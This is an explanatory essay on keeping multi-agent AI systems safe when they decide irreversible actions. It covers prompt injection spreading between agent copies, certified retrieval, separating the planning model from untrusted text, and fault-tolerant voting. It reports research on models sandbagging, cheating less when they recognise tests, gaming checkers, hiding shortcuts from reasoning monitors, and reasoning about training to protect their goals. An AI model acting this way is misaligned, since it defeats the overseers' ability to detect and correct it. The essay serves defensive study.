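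The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. If so, the collections have the same defect as a panel of correlated copies, and their effective number of attacks is far smaller than their number of files. The study's system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

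### How many copies one attack can reach

The Byzantine model suits a hostile input when the attacker controls a limited number of sources and the system can compare them. Suppose three separate services, an access log, a billing system and a monitoring tool, report when somebody last queried the database, and an attacker takes over the monitoring tool. The tool may now return any date, and may give different dates to different copies, which is Byzantine behaviour with f = 1. A trusted program that collects all three reports and takes the middle date gets either a date from an uncompromised service or one that lies between the dates from the two uncompromised services. The same reasoning applies to one compromised agent among several peers, as in the experiments with planted faulty agents.

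The bound on f holds only while the compromise does not spread. Chu warns that a compromised agent can pass an attacker's instructions to its peers because they trust what it sends. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's testers found injected text that agents copied into their own emails, files and messages in simulation. If each compromised agent's output reaches r others and hijacks each with probability q, the number of compromised agents tends to grow when r · q is above 1. A system that starts with f = 1 can then exceed any fixed limit without a second attack.

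A planted document that every copy reads, such as the note in the project folder, doesn't need to spread from one copy to another. Adding copies raises f along with n, so no n satisfies n ≥ 2f + 1, let alone n ≥ 3f + 1.

Five copies of the same model are likely to react to the note in much the same way, particularly if the attacker has refined it on that model. Different models give some protection, because not every attack works on all of them. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. Suppose the panel has five different models, and an attack built for one of them works on each of the other four with probability t, independently. It then captures a majority with probability

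1 − (1 − t)⁴ − 4t(1 − t)³

which is 11% for t = 15% and 69% for t = 50%. If a deletion requires all five votes, the figures fall to 0.05% and 6%. Transfers are probably not independent, though, since an attack that fools two models is more likely than most to fool a third. In one large competition, some strategies worked across several families of model and in 21 of 41 scenarios. An attacker who can query all five models can also look for text that works on all of them.

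Attackers can also transfer attacks from a simulation to a real system. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office, then attack the real one. The attacks carried over, and GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker with a good simulation of a system can therefore make most of the attempts without the defender seeing them.

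A designer has more control over which copies read which documents. If at most k documents are poisoned, f is at most the largest number of copies that any set of k documents can reach. When all five copies read the same ten documents, one poisoned document can compromise all five, so f = 5. If each copy instead reads two documents that no other copy sees, two poisoned documents can compromise at most two copies. Five copies with a trusted counter can tolerate that, as long as the other three reach the right answer from only two documents each.

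### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which carries this division down to single documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for relevant documents and gives them to a model along with the question. The model normally reads them all together, so one hostile document can change how it treats the rest. RobustRAG instead gets a separate answer from each document and combines the answers by a fixed procedure. For free-text answers, one version keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from them.

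Suppose the program finds ten documents about the database and uses each one separately to check whether the company still needs the data. Eight answers are "needed" and two are "retired". At most two documents are poisoned, but nobody knows which. In the worst case, replacing two documents would change two "needed" answers to "retired", which would still leave a majority of six to four for "needed". The program can therefore certify the result against all 45 possible pairs of poisoned documents without detecting any of them.

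A poisoned document can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up b, no k documents can change the result as long as

a − b > 2k

For ten documents and k = 2, the possible results are:

| Votes for the leader and runner-up | After the worst change to two documents | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 8 to 2 | Yes |
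| 8 to 2 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 7 to 3 | 5 to 5 | Only if the rule for ties favours the leader |
| 6 to 4 | 4 to 6 | No |

Because deletion is irreversible, the company could delete the database only if the answer "retired" is certified. Two poisoned documents could then block a useful deletion by changing the vote from 9–1 to 7–3, but they couldn't cause a deletion that the clean documents would have voted down. The number of attempts no longer matters, because the certificate covers every text the two documents could contain, including text an attacker has refined over thousands of tries.

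The certificate means only that poisoning didn't decide the outcome. If the honest documents are out of date, the system will certify an out-of-date answer.

The guarantee also depends on the limit k, which an attacker may be able to exceed easily. Anyone who can plant two documents in a shared folder can probably plant six, and can word them so that the search engine ranks them highly. Counting one vote per source rather than per document helps if creating a new source is harder than creating a new file. ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 successor, gives more weight to documents the search engine ranks as reliable and looks for a large group of documents that don't contradict one another. This helps if attackers find it hard to get their documents ranked highly.

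Ten separate readings use more model calls than one, but the loss of context may be the bigger drawback. If one document records that the database was renamed "Ledger" and another that the auditors need Ledger, separate readings may both miss that the auditors need the database. The method also needs several documents that each contain the answer. If only one memo records the auditors' needs, answers from the other nine documents may outvote it. If those nine give no answer, the memo's answer wins by one vote, a margin that can't be certified against even one poisoned document.

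*Enhancing robustness of LLM-driven multi-agent systems through randomized smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies another certification method to groups of agents. Randomized smoothing runs a decision many times with random changes to the input and certifies an answer that stays stable. The guarantee is probabilistic and normally covers only hostile changes up to a certain size. A planted note can be any size, so the method suits small distortions of messages better than whole documents written by an attacker.

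### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A system can also accept that hostile text will sometimes fool the model that reads it, and limit what that model can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never sees the documents.
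2. When the program needs a fact from a document, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to email the finance team a list of databases that nobody has queried for a year. The plan is to list the databases, find the date of the last query for each, compare the dates and send one email. A planted note can't add a step that sends the data elsewhere, because the model that writes the plan never reads the note, and the model that reads the note can't call tools. This guarantee doesn't rely on voting, and it holds however persuasive the note is and however often the attack is repeated.

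The note can still corrupt values. If the second model takes the date from the project folder, the attacker can make a busy database look idle and get it onto the list. Separation therefore guarantees only that the system's actions are ones the plan could produce for some possible content of the documents. For the email, those actions are fairly harmless. If the plan is "delete every database without a query for a year", they include deleting all the databases, which separation alone doesn't prevent. The policy also has to require, for example, that a deletion depend only on dates from the access log, which outsiders can't edit.

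This approach instead assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the interpreter works correctly, and that somebody has labelled the sources and written sensible policies. An employee who pastes a hostile email into the request gives it directly to the planning model. If the policies are too strict, people get so many approval requests that they may start approving them without reading.

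The agent also becomes less flexible, since it must plan before it reads. It can't handle "do what the client's email asks" unless a person approves the steps, because the action depends on untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

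FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps more of that flexibility. Its planner can choose steps as it goes, while a program labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and withholds untrusted text from the planner where possible. If the planner has to read such text, its later decisions all count as untrusted, and the policy can block consequential actions.

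Each approach can make up for weaknesses in the other. Separation stops a document from adding a deletion to the plan, and a certified vote over ten documents can supply the value that a planned deletion depends on. Two poisoned documents then can't change that value, though three might.

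## Goal-directed deviation

Goal-directed deviation is wrong behaviour that serves an agent's own aim. An agent has an aim in this sense if its errors depend on what they would cause, so the definition needs no theory of machine minds. Keeping planted text away from the planning model doesn't protect the database if deleting it would serve the model's own aim.

A thought experiment distinguishes goal-directed errors from noise and bias. Suppose one database holds logs of the agent's earlier conduct, and the company moves those logs to another database. A copy that misreads dates at random will still err equally often on both. A copy biased against names containing "old" will still vote against whichever database has such a name. But if a copy's wrong votes serve to remove the logs, it will now cast them against the new database instead.

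### Error rates in tests and in use

Suppose the agent votes to delete any database that holds its logs, and one database in 10,000 does. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen databases has only a 9.5% chance of including one. If the agent makes no mistakes in the test, the standard 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 0.3%. That bound is correct for databases in general, but the agent's error rate is 100% on databases that hold its logs.

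Testers can plant logs in the test databases, but the result then depends on whether the agent recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. Some runs began with an extra sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 had seemed almost entirely honest in most of peralice's other honeypots, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

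These results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The sentence may have reminded the model to behave well, which could reduce cheating even if the model had no goal of its own. Still, a tester who ran only the version with the sentence would have underestimated the cheating in the other version by a factor of five.

Recognising a test can also raise a measured rate. According to OpenAI, a model may realise it is in an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that the evaluation rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. In some scenarios the models' reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model believed it was in a test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of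 evaluations to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Some behaviour in tests already fits the definition of goal-directed deviation. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to keep capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Goals stated in the system prompt strongly influenced this kind of deception. The tests are therefore better evidence of what a model may do for a goal it is given than of what goals it already has.

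### Copies that deviate together

Copies of one model can deviate together even if they are forbidden to communicate, because they have the same weights and, in the running example, read the same evidence. If training left the model with an aim that the logs threaten, each copy can reach the same conclusion about the logs on its own. The contents of the database let the copies coordinate without messages, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station without having agreed to meet there.

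Either all copies of a model have an aim that leads them to deviate or none do, so a system of copies can't rely on a bound on f, the number of faulty agents. Suppose any given model has a 1% chance of having such an aim. If five different models acquired it independently, the probability that three or more had it would be about 0.001%. With five copies of one model, the probability that all five have it is 1%, a thousand times higher, and using fifty copies would not lower it. The risk for panels of models from different companies is probably somewhere in between, since even their ordinary errors are correlated.

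A copy with an aim may not act on it every time. As with random errors, if each of five copies independently votes to delete the database with the logs 10% of the time, a majority does so only 0.9% of the time, but if each votes for it 90% of the time, a majority does so 99% of the time. How well voting defends against an aim therefore depends heavily on how consistently the model deviates from one sample to the next.

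### Parts that follow their own interests

Designers of distributed systems faced a related problem long before language models. When machines belong to different people, every owner may gain by cheating a little, so no limit on the number of faulty machines is believable. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) proposes a fault model for this case and describes a backup service built on it. One intended group of users was 500 students in a dormitory who store copies of each other's files. Each student wants the others to store his or her files, but would rather not give up disk space in return.

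The Byzantine-altruistic-rational (BAR) model sorts machines into three classes:

- Altruistic machines follow the protocol even when deviating would benefit them.
- Rational machines deviate if and only if doing so increases their net benefit, as measured by a utility function that the designer knows.
- Byzantine machines may do anything, for any reason.

Aiyer and colleagues assume that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n machines are Byzantine and that all the others are rational, so they don't rely on any altruists. Tolerating one Byzantine machine then takes five machines in total, and tolerating two takes eight.

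The protocol has to make honesty the better choice for the rational machines. Some cheating is easy to punish because the machine's own messages prove it, as when a machine signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply with the wrong contents. Laziness is harder to prove. In some protocols a machine may send a timeout message instead of passing on a request, and the other machines cannot verify whether the timeout was justified. Aiyer and colleagues balance the effort that such options require, so that a selfish machine gains nothing by picking the wrong one.

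The same idea could help with agents whose incentives are known. Suppose training rewarded short answers, and voting to delete requires a written report while voting to keep takes one word. Copies that save effort will vote "keep" too often. Requiring the same report for both votes removes the incentive to favor "keep".

The BAR model is less useful for hidden aims. It counts a machine as Byzantine if it pursues a utility function the designer doesn't know, and it also counts rational machines that collude as Byzantine. Copies that share an aim act like a coalition even if they never communicate. Five copies with the same hidden aim are therefore five Byzantine faults, which no panel of five can tolerate.

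### Covert adversaries and the incentive to cheat

A designer who can't limit how many copies would cheat may still be able to make cheating not worth the risk. Aumann and Lindell introduced a suitable model in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), for cryptographic protocols in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either that adversaries follow the protocol and only try to learn from the messages, or that they might do anything. Covert adversaries fall between the two, because they are willing to cheat unless the other parties are likely to notice.

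In the protocol that Aumann and Lindell start from, one party sends the other a scrambled version of a circuit that computes the result. A dishonest sender could scramble the wrong circuit. In the modified protocol, the sender supplies two scrambled circuits, and the receiver opens one at random to check it. If one of the two is wrong, the receiver finds out half the time. With ten circuits, of which the receiver opens all but one, the chance of catching a single wrong circuit rises to 90%.

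Aumann and Lindell call this chance the deterrence factor, ε. The protocol must detect any attempt to cheat, by any adversary, with probability at least ε. They define it per attempt because an adversary who cheats in only 1% of runs can't be caught in more than 1% of runs, however good the protocol. Similarly, an audit may produce few alarms because the agent rarely deviates or because the audit is bad. The company can only tell which by inserting known deviations and counting how many the auditors find.

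The guarantee covers detection, not prevention. Whether detection deters an agent depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let G be its gain from a deviation that nobody detects and L its loss from one that somebody does, both compared with behaving correctly. Deviating has an expected value of

(1 − ε)G − εL

This is zero or negative, so that deviating doesn't pay, if

ε ≥ G / (G + L)

With ε = 1/2, the loss has to be at least as large as the gain. With ε = 9/10, a loss of one ninth of the gain is enough. If auditors would detect only 5% of deviations (ε = 1/20), the loss has to be at least 19 times the gain.

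Having several copies can make deterrence easier, even when they share an aim. A wrongful deletion takes three wrong votes out of five. If auditors examine each vote independently with probability 20%, and always recognise a dishonest one, they catch at least one of the three with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The loss needed for deterrence drops from four times the gain to about 1.05 times. This only works if the copies care about the joint outcome, so that exposing one counts as a loss for all.

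The condition assumes that the agent compares expected gains and losses and believes that ε applies to the case in front of it. If auditors always check large databases and never small ones, ε is zero for the small ones, whatever its average across all databases. An adversary would target the small databases, just as it would target the weakest of the 100 checks.

The agent also needs something to lose. The students in the backup service have lasting identities, and a cheat can lose their backups, but a copy of a model may exist only for one task. Retraining could be a heavy loss for an agent that cares about what its successors do. It is no loss for one that cares only about the present task or expects the company to replace it next month anyway. If L is zero, the agent can keep trying. Even if each attempt is caught with probability ε = 90%, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds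 with probability 65%.

Finally, Aumann and Lindell require that the protocol never accuse an honest party. A wrong circuit proves cheating, but a wrong vote may be an honest mistake. Penalties don't deter mistakes, and they don't restore the database.

### Chance errors that look directed

An agent doesn't need an aim for its errors to end up exactly where the checks fail. Suppose it keeps generating answers until a checker accepts one. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, β the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the probability that an accepted answer is right:

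r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

Equivalently, the check multiplies the odds of being right by β/α. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 100. That sounds like ample protection, but it depends on how hard the task is:

| Attempts that are right | Average attempts until one passes | Right after one check | Right after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
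| 50% | 2 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 17 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 9% | 91% |

Out of 100,000 attempts at the hardest task, 100 are right, and the checker accepts all of them. It also accepts 999 of the 99,900 wrong attempts. A reviewer who sees only accepted answers therefore finds about ten wrong ones for every right one. The agent made these errors at random, but they look as if it had studied the checker's gaps, because the checker rejected every error that didn't fit one.

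A company that stores only accepted answers loses the evidence it needs to distinguish chance errors from an agent aiming at the gap in the check. When errors are due to chance, about 99 of every 100 wrong attempts fail the check, in many different ways, whereas far more than 1% of wrong attempts pass when the agent is aiming at the gap.

The last column assumes that the second checker's errors are independent of the first's. If both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Aksu's formula also assumes that the checker's errors don't depend on how the agent produced an answer, and training can break that assumption.

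### Training against the checker

Suppose a developer rewards the model whenever the checker accepts its answer. In an idealised case, the model learns to produce exactly the mix of answers that passed. On the hardest task in the table, the acceptance rate then rises from 1.1% to 100%, while the share of right answers rises only from 0.1% to 9%. The model has improved, but by far less than the acceptance rate suggests.

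The checker also no longer works as a safeguard. It used to accept 1% of the model's wrong answers and now accepts all of them, so β/α has fallen from 100 to 1. A second checker with different gaps, which the developer kept out of training, could still raise the share of right answers to 91%. Real training may be worse than this idealised case, because a single trick can pass the check on many tasks, while the model has to find each right answer separately.

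The errors began by chance, but the agent now has a stable tendency to produce whatever passes the checker. This tendency counts as goal-directed by the test with the moving logs, because if the developer changed the checker and kept training, the errors would shift to whatever the new checker missed. If the errors stayed the same after that change, they would be ordinary bias.

The same process can affect what a model writes about its own behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises any written reasoning that mentions a shortcut. If the model sometimes takes the shortcut without mentioning it, training favours those transcripts. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything, but for anyone monitoring the reasoning, the result is the same as if it had.

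### Coherent and incoherent failures

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models' failures look like the pursuit of a goal. They asked the same model the same question many times and, like Fortuna and Bertalanič, separated bias from variance. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total squared error that comes from variance.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability q, its expected squared error is q, of which q² is squared bias and q(1 − q) is variance. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of that error. A model that has a 10% chance of error on every question therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%. A model that is always wrong on a tenth of the questions and always right on the rest has the same accuracy but an error-incoherence of zero. A vote among copies would correct most of the first model's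 errors but none of the second's.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety-related behaviour, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Even among answers to the same question, those above the median length were more incoherent than those below it, although both groups were about equally accurate. Some questions may allow more plausible answers when argued at length, which would produce the same pattern in any model.

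The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their remaining errors were more incoherent.

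Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This suggests averaging several answers as a remedy, which they tested by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Averaging groups of up to 32 answers reduced only the variance, as expected. They note that an agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't reset the world between attempts. Voting on a deletion before carrying it out avoids that problem.

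*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the paper's experiments, and that the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" is much broader than the paper's definition, the share of error due to variance. A reply from the paper's side agrees that the term caused confusion, suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and concedes that some of the writing overstated the implications. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

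Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, defended its main conclusions. He pointed out that measures of intelligence and incoherence rose together in two out of three settings. These were the optimiser experiment and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations. Neither setting is close to an agent at work, so the finding about the length of reasoning is much stronger than the one about intelligence.

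RobertM imagined a model that rarely errs, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why anyone should find it reassuring that 99.9% of its errors would be incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a goal the model was not trained to pursue would differ between instances and change over time. If so, copies would seldom deviate together, and a majority vote would stop most deviations.

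But the measure is an average over questions. A model that deviates every time in one case out of a million would have a squared bias of one in a million. All copies of the model would agree on that case, and it could be the one involving the logs. Sohl-Dickstein is right that a consistent schemer would show up as bias, provided that the test includes the cases where it schemes and that it behaves the same way in the test as in use.

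Hägele and colleagues make an exception for flawed training objectives. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. As models become more capable, variance and the first kind of bias should shrink, leaving the second as the main source of error. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were not seriously flawed in this way. A model trained against a leaky checker does have a flawed objective, so their results are not evidence that its errors would be incoherent.

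### Reasoning about training and grading

Transcripts from recent models contain the kind of reasoning that goal-directed deviation would need. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (October 2026) reported a pattern they had noticed in Apollo Research's standard tests. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when choosing what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

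A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change its goals, and pursue them afterwards. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. If they are right, the habit came from training against checkers and did not develop separately.

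OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some examples the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others it considered that possibility and went ahead anyway. The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task rather than its purpose), cheating and overreach.

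These observations don't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who measured what is typical of failures on ordinary questions. Nearly all of a model's failures can be incoherent even if it occasionally reasons about its future training. The low frequency of such reasoning would be reassuring if the cases were random, but when copies of a model all react to the same cue, the frequency matters less than whether that cue is present in a decision that can't be undone.

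Reasoning of this kind is not evidence that a model carries a harmful aim of its own from training into use, but it weakens the objection that models don't think about such things.

### Worst-case and average-case design

The argument for assuming the worst is that the company doesn't know how likely deliberate deviation is. Tests can't put an upper limit on the rate of a deviation that depends on what is at stake, and a shared aim would appear in every copy of an agent at once. A design that survives deliberate deviation also survives accidents with the same effects, including errors that an imperfect checker misses, so the company doesn't have to find out whether a deviation is deliberate or accidental.

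Engineers who design for the average case can reply that they are working on the failures that actually happen. Muddled reasoning on long tasks is common and measurable, and resampling or better checks will reduce it. Worst-case design is expensive. If engineers using copies of one model can't defend any limit on f, the number of faulty copies, below the total n, then strictly speaking a vote among the copies guarantees nothing, and the company would have to give up voting even though it removes many ordinary mistakes.

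Suppose the agents review 10,000 databases a year, all of which the company needs, and ordinary errors destroy 0.5% of them, or 50. Suppose also that with probability s the copies share an aim that leads them to destroy all 10,000. The expected losses from ordinary errors and from the shared aim are equal when s is 0.5%. Nobody can currently estimate s well enough to say whether it is above or below 0.5%, so the comparison doesn't show where to spend the effort.

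The company can limit the worst case without knowing s. Suppose an ordinary program, which the agents can't alter, stops all deletions after every 100 until a person has confirmed that nothing important is missing. Agents with a shared aim could then destroy at most 100 databases before somebody notices, and the expected loss would exceed that from a year's ordinary errors only if s is above 50%. Reducing ordinary errors then becomes the better use of effort. The limit depends on the person recognising a bad deletion, and it does little good if the agents need to destroy only one particular database.

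## Models that count Byzantine faults and honest mistakes separately

An honest mistake does less damage to a protocol than a Byzantine fault, so hybrid fault models set a separate limit for each type of fault and require only the redundancy that type needs. A designer who instead treats every copy that might be wrong as Byzantine soon runs out of copies.

### Hybrid fault models

Hybrid fault models came from work on flight computers. Under the 3f + 1 bound, four, five or six processors all tolerate only one fault. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, point out that the fifth and sixth processors lower reliability because they add parts that can fail. Six processors can survive more faults of some kinds than four can, but a model with only one type of fault doesn't account for this.

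In 1988, Thambidurai and Park divided faults into three types and gave each its own number:

- a asymmetric faults, in which a processor may send different wrong values to different receivers. These are Byzantine faults.
- s symmetric faults, in which a processor sends the same wrong value to everyone.
- b benign faults, in which the value is missing or so clearly corrupt that every receiver can tell.

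Their condition for agreement on what each processor sent is

n > 2a + 2s + b + m, with m ≥ a

where m is the number of times the processors relay what they heard. If all faults are Byzantine, m = a and the condition becomes n > 3a, as before. With six processors and one relay, the system can tolerate a Byzantine fault together with a symmetric one, a Byzantine fault together with two benign ones, or two symmetric faults. The classical analysis promises only one fault of any kind.

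A copy that sincerely votes "delete" when "keep" is right has a symmetric fault. The algorithm ensures that all honest copies record that vote as "delete", but it doesn't correct the vote.

Extra fault types also make proofs harder to get right. Thambidurai and Park published a proof of their algorithm, but Lincoln and Rushby found that it fails with five processors if the sender has a benign fault and one receiver is Byzantine. The three honest receivers tell one another that nothing valid arrived, and the voting rule discards those reports as errors. Each honest receiver is left with only the value from the Byzantine receiver, which can send a different value to each. Lincoln and Rushby's early repairs also failed, despite convincing informal proofs. They then checked by computer a corrected algorithm that distinguishes a processor that sends nothing valid from one that correctly reports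 receiving nothing valid.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, instead sort faults by the property they threaten. They allow for t Byzantine copies, d deceitful copies and q benign copies. Deceitful copies send conflicting messages to make the honest ones disagree, but otherwise follow the protocol. Benign copies may crash or send outdated messages, but never conflicting ones. (In this model q is a number of faulty copies, and the letter h stands for the quorum size.) When message delays are unbounded for a time, consensus is possible only if

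n > 3t + d + 2q

and the Basilic protocols achieve it whenever this holds. Ten copies can therefore tolerate three deceitful and three benign copies at once, since 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, but only three Byzantine ones.

Tolerating deceitful copies requires the least redundancy because they leave evidence. Every copy signs its messages, so two conflicting messages from one copy prove that it was deceitful. The other copies then exclude it and wait for fewer votes. A silent copy leaves no such proof, since it may only be slow.

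An honest mistake about the database fits badly into this scheme. The mistaken copy sends no conflicting messages, so the other copies can't exclude it. It doesn't delay the decision either, and it helps the group reach a wrong one. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that a correct process can check for itself whether a value is valid, but a language model can get that check wrong.

### Honest copies that approve a wrong action

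*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, July 2026) presents a fault model built around this case. Somebody proposes an action, every copy receives the same evidence, and each signs one vote to approve, reject or abstain. The system acts once it holds q signed approvals. "Honest" means only that a copy follows the protocol.

In one example, an operator asks to give a software deployment account write access to a production system that it could previously only read. Each copy signs its vote correctly, answers on time and votes once. The protocol runs without error and a quorum approves, but the new access breaks a separation between systems that the company requires.

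No rule that only counts votes can prevent an action when enough copies of an agent approve it by mistake. Suppose a rule allows a database to be deleted when five copies sign approvals. In one situation, nobody needs the database and the five copies are right. In another, auditors need it, but nothing in the evidence mentions them, and the same five copies approve the deletion by mistake. The signed votes are identical, so the rule allows both deletions. A stricter rule has the same problem with any set of votes it accepts.

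He and Yu conclude that a guarantee needs something besides the votes, such as a program that can decide whether the action is valid, a trusted verifier, or independent evidence that settles the question. Otherwise, the designer must assume a limit on how many honest copies approve the same wrong action.

Shared bias sets a minimum error rate here, as it does for a panel. If a group of copies can reach a quorum by itself, the system fails at least as often as a shared cause makes the whole group approve the same wrong action.

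The floor applies only if the group can reach a quorum alone. With five copies of one model and two of another, a quorum of six always includes a vote from the second model, so an error confined to the first model can't cause a deletion. However, any two of the seven copies can block a useful deletion.

### Three conditions on the quorum

The model adds two limits to f. At most e honest copies approve a wrong action, and at most u honest copies fail to give a usable vote for a right one. The designer chooses small probabilities δ and ε with which the panel may exceed e and u respectively, so both limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ − ε.

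A vote can be unusable because the copy wrongly rejects the action, abstains or answers too late. The counting program may also fail to match votes that mean the same thing. In He and Yu's example, two models write the same storage permission with its fields in different orders. A program that compares the raw text treats them as two different actions and splits the vote.

The quorum size q then has to meet three conditions:

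- q > f + e, so that a wrong action can't pass. It can collect at most f Byzantine approvals and e mistaken ones.
- 2q − n > f, so that two conflicting decisions can't both pass. This is the quorum overlap from the 3f + 1 bound. The number e doesn't appear because a mistaken honest copy still votes only once.
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that a right action can pass even if every Byzantine copy stays silent.

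A suitable quorum size q exists if both n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u. If honest copies never make mistakes and always give usable votes, e and u are zero and the conditions reduce to n > 3f. With n = 3f + 1, the only possible quorum size is 2f + 1, the same as in PBFT.

For seven copies with f = 1 and u = 1, the conditions give:

| e | To stop wrong actions | To prevent conflicting decisions | To let right actions pass | Possible quorum |
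|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At least 4 | At least 5 | At most 5 | 5 |
| 3 | At least 5 | At least 5 | At most 5 | 5 |
| 4 | At least 6 | At least 5 | At most 5 | None |

Adding an eighth copy makes a quorum of six possible if e stays at 4. If the new copy shares the others' misconception, e rises to 5. A quorum then requires seven votes, but only six are guaranteed. A copy that repeats the others' mistakes raises n and e by the same amount, so it never helps to satisfy n > 2f + e + u.

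Separate limits can reduce the number of copies needed. If a designer counted mistaken copies as Byzantine, tolerating one Byzantine copy and two honestly mistaken ones would require 3 × (1 + 2) + 1 = 10 copies. With separate limits and u = 1, six copies and a quorum of four meet all three conditions.

Only the condition q > f + e is new. The other two are Basilic's conditions for a system without deceitful copies, with u in place of its benign faults. He and Yu present the two models as more different than they are, partly because they describe deceitful copies as unable to equivocate, which is the opposite of Basilic's definition.

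When a trusted program counts the votes, the condition on conflicting decisions no longer applies. Five copies with f = 1 and u = 1 can then use a quorum of three, but only if e is at most 1.

The value of e also depends on how much risk the company accepts. In the earlier panel of five honest copies that share a misconception about 5% of needed databases, at least three are wrong in about 5.8% of cases. If the company accepts a 6% risk for each needed database, e is 2 and three votes are enough. If it wants the risk below 5%, e is 5 and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

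### Measuring e and u

The protocol does not determine e and u, so He and Yu propose measuring them for a particular panel and kind of task. Testers record the panel's votes on proposals they already know to be right or wrong. They count the mistaken approvals of each wrong proposal and choose e so that this count exceeds it with probability at most δ, after allowing for sampling error. They find u from the right proposals in the same way.

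To illustrate the calculation, He and Yu imagine 1,000 changes to access permissions, half of them wrong, and a panel of seven with f = 1. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so they need seven votes to be safe but can count on only four. A panel drawn from three model families has e = 2 and u = 1, and can use a quorum of five. He and Yu made these numbers up. Their paper describes experiments to measure e and u but reports no results from them, so it doesn't show that mixing models lowers e this much.

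Showing that a risk is small takes a very large test. To support a claim that the panel exceeds e on only one in a million wrong proposals, testers would need to try about three million of them without the panel ever exceeding e.

Testers also need to know the right answers. A program can check whether a permission crosses a forbidden boundary, but testers may not find out whether a company still needed a database until months after the deletion, when somebody looks for it. The proposals with known answers are probably easier, and a panel may make fewer shared mistakes on them than on the rest.

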